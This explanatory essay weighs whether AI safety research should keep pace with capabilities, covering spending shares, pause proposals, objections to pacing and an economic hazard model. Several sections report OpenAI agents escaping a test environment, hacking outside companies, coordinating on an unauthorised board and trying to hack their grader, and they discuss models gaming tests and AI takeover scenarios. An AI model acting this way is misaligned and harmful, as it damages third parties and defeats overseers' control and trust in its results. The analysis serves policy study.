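# Should AI safety research keep pace with AI capabilities? Arguments, spending ratios, history and enforcement

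## What it means for safety work to keep pace

AI companies do capability research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Many researchers, executives and lawmakers hold that safety research should keep pace with capability research, and many of them think it is falling behind. This became an active policy question in the second half of 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development across the industry. People mean different things by "keep pace", and a company can keep pace in one sense while falling behind in another.

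### Compute and its three uses

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a developer's compute among three uses. The first is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, computer code and other work for paying customers. The second is capability research, which includes training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. The third is safety research, which covers alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing, and safeguards against misuse.

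Capability research, safety research and serving customers all use the same chips. Computing time spent on a safety experiment earns no revenue and trains no stronger model, so safety research competes with both other uses. In Gan's numerical scenario, capability research takes half of all compute, safety research takes 5 percent and customers get the remaining 45. Safety research then has 5 percent of total compute but about 9 percent of research compute, so a safety share means little unless the total is specified.

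Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. A safety team in such a company can get more chips every year and still have a shrinking share of the total.

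Safety effort is hard to measure for two reasons. First, safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, expects most research to be a mixture of both. Second, compute is not the only input to research. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model does, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A low share of compute therefore does not show the company's total effort.

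### Four readings of "keep pace"

Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and commented that "efforts to mitigate these risks may fail to keep up" with development. Many people in the field share this worry, but it leaves open whether keeping up should be measured in money, results, or something else.

Keeping pace could mean that safety research gets a fixed percentage of the budget as it grows, or at least some minimum percentage. The AI Futures Project suggests that governments could require frontier developers to put 25 percent of their compute into safety research whose results they publish. This is the easiest reading to check, since an auditor with access to the company can count chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the division of compute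 as one of three figures the public could use to follow the speed of AI development. But a share measures only the resources put into safety research, and people want the research for its results.

The most literal reading of "keeping pace" is equal growth. If capabilities improve twice as fast as before, safety results should arrive twice as fast too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Safety research has no comparable estimate. Gan notes that nobody has measured how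 much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so there is no agreed way to tell whether safety results have doubled.

On the sufficiency reading, safety work keeps pace if safeguards are adequate for current models before anyone builds stronger ones, regardless of growth rates. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a proposal of this type in November 2026. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common capability limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Safety research could pass this test while growing more slowly than capability, if the remaining problems turned out to be easy, or fail it while growing much faster. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as adequate.

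The last reading asks developers to slow capability down so that safety work has more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said more broadly that development may have to go at a pace that gives society time to harden itself against new capabilities, in a podcast interview quoted by Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Slowing down is a method, and a developer that uses it still needs a standard for when it has slowed enough. Sufficiency is the obvious candidate.

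### A worked example

A developer might spend 95 units on capability research and 5 on safety research. If it quadruples both a year later, it will spend 380 and 20.

Safety's share of the research budget has stayed at 5 percent, so the developer has kept pace on the fixed-share reading. But the gap between safety spending and the rest of the budget has grown from 90 to 360. A critic can accurately cite the gap, and the company can accurately cite the share, but the gap is less informative. At any constant share below one half, it grows in proportion to the budget, so a wider gap may mean only that the company got bigger.

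These numbers are close to real ones. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, and the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Whether the safeguards suffice depends on how hard the safety problems are, and neither the share, the gap nor any other budget figure measures that. If making the next model safe takes 12 units of safety work, 20 is more than enough. A developer that spent 385 units on capabilities and 15 on safety would also have adequate safeguards, even though safety's share would be below 4 percent. If the next model needs 60 units, however, 20 is far too little, even though safety's share has held steady at 5 percent.

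Equal growth in spending does not guarantee equal growth in results either. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets, while the growth of safety knowledge depends on the *share* of compute that safety research gets, regardless of the amount. (Gan measures this knowledge by how far it cuts the risk from a given model, with each equal step halving the risk.) If both budgets quadruple, safety's share stays the same, so safety knowledge accumulates no faster than before. Capability research, however, becomes twice as fast if its speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan assumes these relationships and has not measured them. Other assumptions would give a different result, possibly one that favours safety.

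Slowing down gives the developer more time for safety work. Say it spends 20 a year on safety and its next model, which needs 60, is a year away. If it takes three years instead, it will have spent 60 on safety by the time the model arrives, without raising its yearly safety budget. This works only if researchers can use the extra time to prepare for a stronger model before they have one to study.

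### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known early demand to hold capability back came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months (reposted in Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*). They also wanted powerful systems to be developed "only once we are confident" that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable (quoted in Longterm Wiki, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*). The letter thus combined a slowdown of fixed length with a sufficiency standard, but nothing guaranteed that six months would be long enough to meet that standard.

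The Future of Life Institute more or less conceded this a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and that it mainly hoped companies racing one another would use the pause to coordinate. It also narrowed the request to the largest training runs, perhaps those above some threshold of computation. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

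Other proposals tied a pause to evidence rather than a date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a sufficiency rule that relies mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities to trigger a pause. It contrasts this scheme with earlier calls for a moratorium, which were not linked to such tests. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

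By the summer of 2026, employees of the AI companies were making the demand themselves. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication includes 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2, Willison (2026) quoted a total of 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent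 of Google DeepMind's.

The statement's signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

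Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories asked no company to slow down at the time. They did not state what would justify slowing later, by how much, on what measure of capability, or who would decide. Nor did they set a safety standard or a share of resources for safety. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was right, because it let people with very different views of the danger sign. That is a fair defence of the letter as a way to build a coalition, but it means the signatures are only weak evidence that the signatories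 agree on when to slow down, even though they are good evidence that many people at these companies want the means to do so.

In a September 4 statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the July letter and called on frontier developers to pace development together. They objected to a rush to build highly capable AI before anyone had solved alignment and safety. Amodei had signed the July letter, which sought the option to slow down, but in his essay that same month he wanted companies to use it. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the time gained.

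### How pacing differs from a pause

A pause stops a specified kind of capability work, usually until a date or until a condition holds. Pacing controls how fast capability advances, and need not stop it. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Companies would keep building stronger models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The AI Futures Project defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get built in a given jurisdiction, and lists a temporary pause as the simplest of four ways to do that. Every pause is a form of pacing under this definition, whereas Amodei treats the two as alternatives. Some of the public disagreement over whether the July signatories "want a pause" comes from these different definitions.

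A pause on capability work doesn't automatically give safety research a chance to catch up, either. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, a company may use its compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle, because that rule is easy to enforce. Safety research that needs the company's chips would then stop too. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research during a pause, but warns that regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capability work. Gan therefore treats a pause that redirects the freed research compute to safety as a separate policy.

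A pause and a slowdown also affect different risks. Gan distinguishes the risk of using a model of a given strength, which builds up each month, from the risk of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the second risk while it lasts but leaves the models already in use as risky as before. A slowdown spreads the same move over more months. In Gan's model, this leaves the risk of the move itself unchanged and adds months of exposure along the way, so a slowdown lowers the total risk only if safety research progresses enough in the extra time.

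## The argument for pacing and the main objections

The argument for pacing has four premises:

1. The more an AI system can do, the more damage it can cause if it pursues the wrong goals or serves the wrong people.
2. Learning how to make such systems safe takes time and skilled labour.
3. This knowledge is worth most when it arrives before the capability it has to handle.
4. Developers left alone will not wait for it.

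If all four are true, someone has to put the two kinds of research in the right order, by speeding up safety research, slowing down capability research, or both.

The argument can hold even if its premises have exceptions. Danger may eventually fall as capability rises, because a mature science of AI could make even very strong systems safe, but the argument requires only that danger rise over the next few generations of models. Doing safety research first also matters most for harms that nobody can undo. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, its developer can fix the fault afterwards, and society loses fairly little from the delay.

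The claim about developers rests mainly on commercial pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls an outright race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He agrees with Amodei on this but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

### Differential technological development

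In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence which technologies come first. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had offensive weapons.

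Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for research funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as alignment methods do for AI. Defensive technologies protect against it from outside. An example would be a tool that patches software holes before attackers find them. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. For example, a narrow model that only designs proteins might substitute for a general-purpose agent.

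Pacing applies the half of this principle that calls for delay. A government could accept the principle and still leave capability research alone, putting all its effort into safety and defence.

### The safety range and the capability frontier

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a simple model of the ordering problem, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and builds on. A developer's *capability frontier* is the level of capability it has reached so far, and its *safety range* is the level it can develop or deploy safely. Capability research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the safety range. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays above the frontier.

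A developer also needs to track and forecast both levels, which Carlsmith calls *risk evaluation*. It needs *capability restraint* too, the ability to stop, slow or steer development when the frontier is about to pass the safety range. This picture is a version of the sufficiency reading of "keep pace". It simplifies by putting capability on one scale, when a real model might be safe to use for writing software but unsafe to give to biologists.

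Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the picture to argue against the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing often count on safety research to make it safe. But much of that research only evaluates risk, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities or auditing for hidden goals, and a warning is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models also depend on the developer being able to stop, because most work only up to some level of capability.

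Their more general argument is that faster development leaves researchers less time to use each model to advance safety. If development runs twice as fast, each model is replaced in half the time, so researchers reach every later level of capability with less safety knowledge.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four generations of models each spend a year at the frontier, and that safety researchers learn 1 unit a year from the weakest generation, then 2, 4 and 8 from the stronger ones. They would have learned 15 units by the time the fifth generation arrived. If development went twice as fast, each generation would last six months, and they would have learned 7.5.

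The halving holds only if researchers learn no more per month than before. A developer could make up the loss by doubling its safety staff, if twice as many people learn twice as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that in a race, competition will instead pull both human and AI labour into capability work.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei had long argued that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. In September 2026 he wrote that this was no longer enough, and gave two reasons.

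One was the speed of AI progress, which according to Amodei had increased drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. As in the arithmetic above, it leaves less and less time to study each generation.

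In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that the difference matters less than it may seem, because even a 20 percent chance is high enough to require a plan.

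Amodei's other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, made the attack while taking a cybersecurity test. Roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reported the findings of a METR investigation. About 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to try to work out how to get past the test.

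Amodei stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

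The attack itself is good evidence that a leading developer's agents could cooperate on a large scale in ways their developer did not intend. The botnet is a forecast, which assumes that capability will keep growing quickly while alignment and containment improve little. Amodei's best support for that assumption is that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so one company's carelessness is not the whole explanation. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people get.

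A sceptic could answer that the remedy is a better-sealed test environment, which a company can build without slowing anything else. But OpenAI slowed frontier development while it hardened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so it evidently wanted more time. Developers do sometimes slow down, then, without being legally required to. However, OpenAI did so after its agents had attacked another company, and pacing would require developers to slow down before such an incident.

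### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause letter was that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Current models can do all these things, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine" for researchers.

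The invented numbers above support him on this. An extra year with the weakest generation adds 1 unit of safety knowledge, while an extra year with the fourth adds 8. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have delayed the models of 2026, but it would not have given researchers more time to study them before the next ones came.

It might still have helped in other ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that many of the risks need social answers as well as technical ones, such as laws or an agreement between rival states, and that these take time whatever AI can do. Legislators started writing rules in 2023 without many examples of misbehaving agents, though they may have needed such examples to feel any urgency. Some people think it is too early to pause even now. Patel's episode is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake".

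Supporters of slowing down also disagree about how much time they need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. (Rivalry with China comes up again with enforcement.)

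Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, would also stop some work entirely. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, and thinks they should therefore pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. All three accept roughly the same premises but differ over how fast safety knowledge would grow in the time gained. Formal models of delay try to capture that rate.

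### "Safety research needs strong models to study"

One objection to pacing is that if alignment research depends on having capable systems, slowing capability also slows alignment, so the delay achieves little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this objection fairly before arguing against it. The hard problem is aligning systems with human-level or superhuman abilities, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because no experiment on a 2023 chatbot could have shown how hundreds of capable agents behave when they organise themselves.

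The objection works well against a slowdown that begins while models are still too weak to be informative, but less well against one that begins now. If strong models are the best thing to study, researchers should want plenty of time with each one, and they get less time when models are replaced quickly.

But after two years with the same generation of models, researchers may have learned most of what they can from it about its successors. A long stop at one capability level would run into this problem unless they had plenty of theory or security work that needed no new model. A slowdown would avoid it if capability rose in small steps, with time for study after each.

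### "Safety work often advances capability"

Some of the most successful safety research has also made AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as alignment research that Christiano helped to develop. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it on versions of GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race.

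Extra money for safety can therefore raise the capability frontier as well as the safety range, and its value depends on which it raises more. A test that detects hidden goals probably improves a model's abilities far less than training on human feedback did.

This is a reason to choose safety projects carefully and to distrust plans that rely only on a bigger safety budget, but it is a weak argument against pacing. If safety work also advances capabilities, a developer that wants to keep the frontier below the safety range has even more need to limit the frontier directly.

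### "A slowdown stores up progress and releases it all at once"

While developers hold back, chips keep improving and researchers keep having ideas. When the restriction ends, developers can use all these advances at once and make one large jump. Sam Altman gave a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that building AGI sooner would probably slow the later rise to stronger systems because there would be less unused computing power.

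With the invented numbers, the problem can be serious. Suppose a pause keeps the first generation at the frontier for three years while research continues in the background. Developers then skip to the fourth generation, which arrives on its original date. By the time the fifth arrives, researchers have learned 3 units from the first generation and 8 from the fourth. The total is 11, compared with 15 without a pause, because they never studied the second and third generations.

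How much progress builds up depends on what the rule stops. Lifland estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research and development continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. The company recovers nearly all the lost time by improving its methods during the six weeks.

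Limits on the research itself work better in Lifland's projections. If a developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each stronger model to help build the next, the median delay would be about two months for fully automating AI research and about three and a half to five months for automating nearly all white-collar work. The distributions are wide, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the results suggest that the build-up objection is strongest against a rule that stops only training runs. Christiano's proposal to pause algorithmic progress would directly address the build-up of ideas, but it would not stop chips from accumulating.

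A regulator could also lift a restriction gradually. Developers would still have the stored progress, but they would have to release it in steps, and safety researchers could study the models in between.

### "Delay forgoes cures and growth"

This objection is personal for Amodei. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, even a short delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

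The usual reply is that a catastrophe could permanently destroy the benefits that a delay would only postpone. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century. A one-year delay would lose about 1 percent of the total. If a catastrophe would wipe out all the benefits, the delay is worth it as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. The calculation is very different for someone who will die within the year without a new treatment. People who care mostly about those alive and ill today can reasonably accept more risk than people who care mostly about future generations.

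The delay may also do less harm than it seems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) uses medicine as an example of how AI's effects can lag behind its abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If trials are the bottleneck, a year's slowdown in frontier AI development should delay cures by less than a year, particularly as researchers could keep using existing models in the meantime. Kapoor and his co-authors use the example to get people to ask how drug testing could become faster, not to defend slowing down.

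### "AI can automate safety research and catch up"

AI systems can do alignment research as well as be the subject of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount that OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind has also suggested that future AI could improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. If millions of AI systems could do decades of safety research in a few months, a developer might do better to build them quickly than to slow down.

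Much depends on whether AI speeds up capability research or safety research first. There are good reasons to expect capability research to come first. Its progress can be measured with clear scores, such as benchmark results or how well a model predicts text, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep those that work. Much of safety research lacks such scores. A model that behaves well on a test may be aligned, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Companies also earn more from a stronger model than from a better understanding of an old one.

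Kapoor and colleagues lend this side some support, although they were not writing about safety research specifically. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, the parts of safety research that need judgement will be among the last to speed up. These are first results, and the team plans to repeat the tests with improved models.

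On the other side, safety research usually needs less compute, so it may be limited by a shortage of skilled people, while capability research is limited by a shortage of chips. In that case, a sudden supply of cheap automated researchers would help safety more. People can also check the results of much safety work, such as when an agent searches for security holes, writes tests, or looks for prompts that make another model misbehave. And a developer can choose to assign its automated researchers to safety.

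Capability research probably has the advantage by default, because developers already have both the scores and the commercial motive, but this is partly a choice. Amodei proposes a waiting period that would bar the use of a much stronger new model for capability research for 60 to 90 days. As he words it, the rule would still allow the model to be used for safety research, so safety research could have it first.

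Trust is a harder problem than speed, because a developer would rely on AI systems to find out whether AI systems are safe, and a misaligned one might do careless or deliberately misleading work. People would have to check the results, which again takes human time. The systems would also have to become good enough at safety research before they became too dangerous to use for it. Lifland calls the companies' plans in this area "nebulous". Even with help from AI, he does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence.

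Pacing is compatible with automating safety research. If AI systems are about to make safety research much faster, extra months at that stage are worth more than at any earlier stage.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and his co-authors also question how much the speed of capability research matters. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. Two of them had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they count even such transformative technologies as "normal".

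Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which leads the critics to concentrate on slowing capability. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not want to depend on every model being aligned or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

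Their case is strongest for harms that spread through ordinary adoption, such as lost jobs, because employers need years to reorganise around a new technology and governments can respond during that time. It is weaker for harms that don't depend on adoption, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Resilience would still help, since better-defended companies are harder to hack, but companies would need to strengthen their defences before stronger agents arrived.

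Kapoor and his co-authors accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. If institutions are the slowest part of the system, a slowdown gives them longer to adapt. That helps only if they use the extra time to reform, and limiting capability research does not make them do so.

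## Models of how much safety work a given speed requires

Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much each extra month improves safety. Nobody has measured this, but economists have modeled different possibilities. In some models a year of delay removes most of the danger, and in others it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Gan's paper on risk ceilings and development deadlines has the most detailed of these models. It covers a single developer during takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all mental work. Rivals appear only as a deadline for the developer. Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. These inputs are that group's judgments about one scenario, not measurements, so every percentage below is conditional on them.

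### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Gan puts capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. Capability rises at this speed:

speed = research productivity × √(compute used for capability research)

Research productivity rises tenfold along the scale because the developer's own models help build their successors. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and compute grows eightfold, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start (10 × √8). The developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 months to cover the second.

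Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger by e^(−S). Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the danger from the current model and every later one. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns by studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 percent to 100 percent, a factor of 20, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

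The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard has the two parts described earlier, a distinction Gan takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: *state hazard*, which builds up with every month a model is in use, and *step hazard*, which builds up with every unit of capability gained. Together they give:

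hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Gan converts hazards into a probability by adding them up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year totals 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project judges the probability to be 75 percent for a takeoff period at full speed, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39.

### When a slower pace lowers the risk

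If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only does harm, because it adds state hazard without reducing step hazard. In Gan's scenario, a rule that held capability research to 7.7 percent of compute would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and, if safety research were useless, raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

When safety research does achieve something, Gan has a test for whether one more month of pause is worthwhile, supposing that the developer then carries on exactly as it would have done:

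hazard saved = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of waiting

At the start of the scenario, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 to S. The hazard still ahead is 1.39, and a month of waiting adds only about 0.002 to the hazard because the first model is not very dangerous. Waiting that month therefore lowers total hazard by a net 0.117. By month 16, waiting another month raises total hazard, because the model in use is dangerous and little hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

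These numbers depend on what the developer does with its idle research compute. If it moves that compute into safety research, it learns about twice as fast and the first month saves 0.255. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and a pause stops being worthwhile about a month sooner.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan works out when a regulator can guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed some ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. A regulator might want the limit on delay because a rival could catch up in about a year.

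The scenario's ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together. Before any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe within the month would be about 94 percent likely.) This state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17.2 months.

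The developer has 30 months available, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes. If research is half as productive as assumed, no schedule can keep both. The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because this calculation lets the developer spend all 30 months on safety and still reach the end of the capability scale.

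A regulator that imposes the ceiling anyway may increase the total risk. Gan simulates one simple way to comply, in which the developer slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. With safety research at half the assumed productivity, the developer falls 25 months behind, and at a quarter it falls 52 months behind. In the second case, the ceiling raises the total probability of catastrophe by 20 points (if the risk at full speed is still 75 percent), because the developer spends years at a monthly hazard that is low but adds up. A cap on monthly hazard limits total risk only weakly, since a cap of 0.049 a month allows a probability of catastrophe of up to 77 percent over 30 months.

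### What the assumed productivity rests on

This calculation depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan calls the central unknown. At the "fitted" value, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan derives this value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a regime in which outside assessors cap each company's risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan models that regime as an initial 12-month pause in compute growth and solves for the productivity that gives 40 percent.

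So 0.57 is a fraction of a number derived from a guess. The ceiling also depends on that guess, because Gan sets it so that the simulated developer, at the fitted productivity, uses exactly the year of delay that the deadline allows.

Other forecasters put the danger lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. When Gan reruns the scenario with a lower risk, the required productivity stays at 0.57 because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. But if a regulator kept the ceiling at 0.049 and the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the same arithmetic would require about 3.6 halvings instead of 5.8, and a productivity of about 0.35.

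The length of the takeoff period matters less. With 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.50.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also describes a plan under which the developer can keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its compute for safety research, and capability does not advance. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, one year late.

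The second part takes only a small share of the developer's compute, because that compute quadruples during the year of learning. An eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. For the remaining 18 months, capability research gets that eighth and safety research gets the other seven eighths.

This plan works if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. That is higher than the earlier minimum of 0.57, mainly because the earlier figure left out the step hazard from developing stronger models. At 0.69 times the fitted productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. At the fitted productivity, it leaves 2 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

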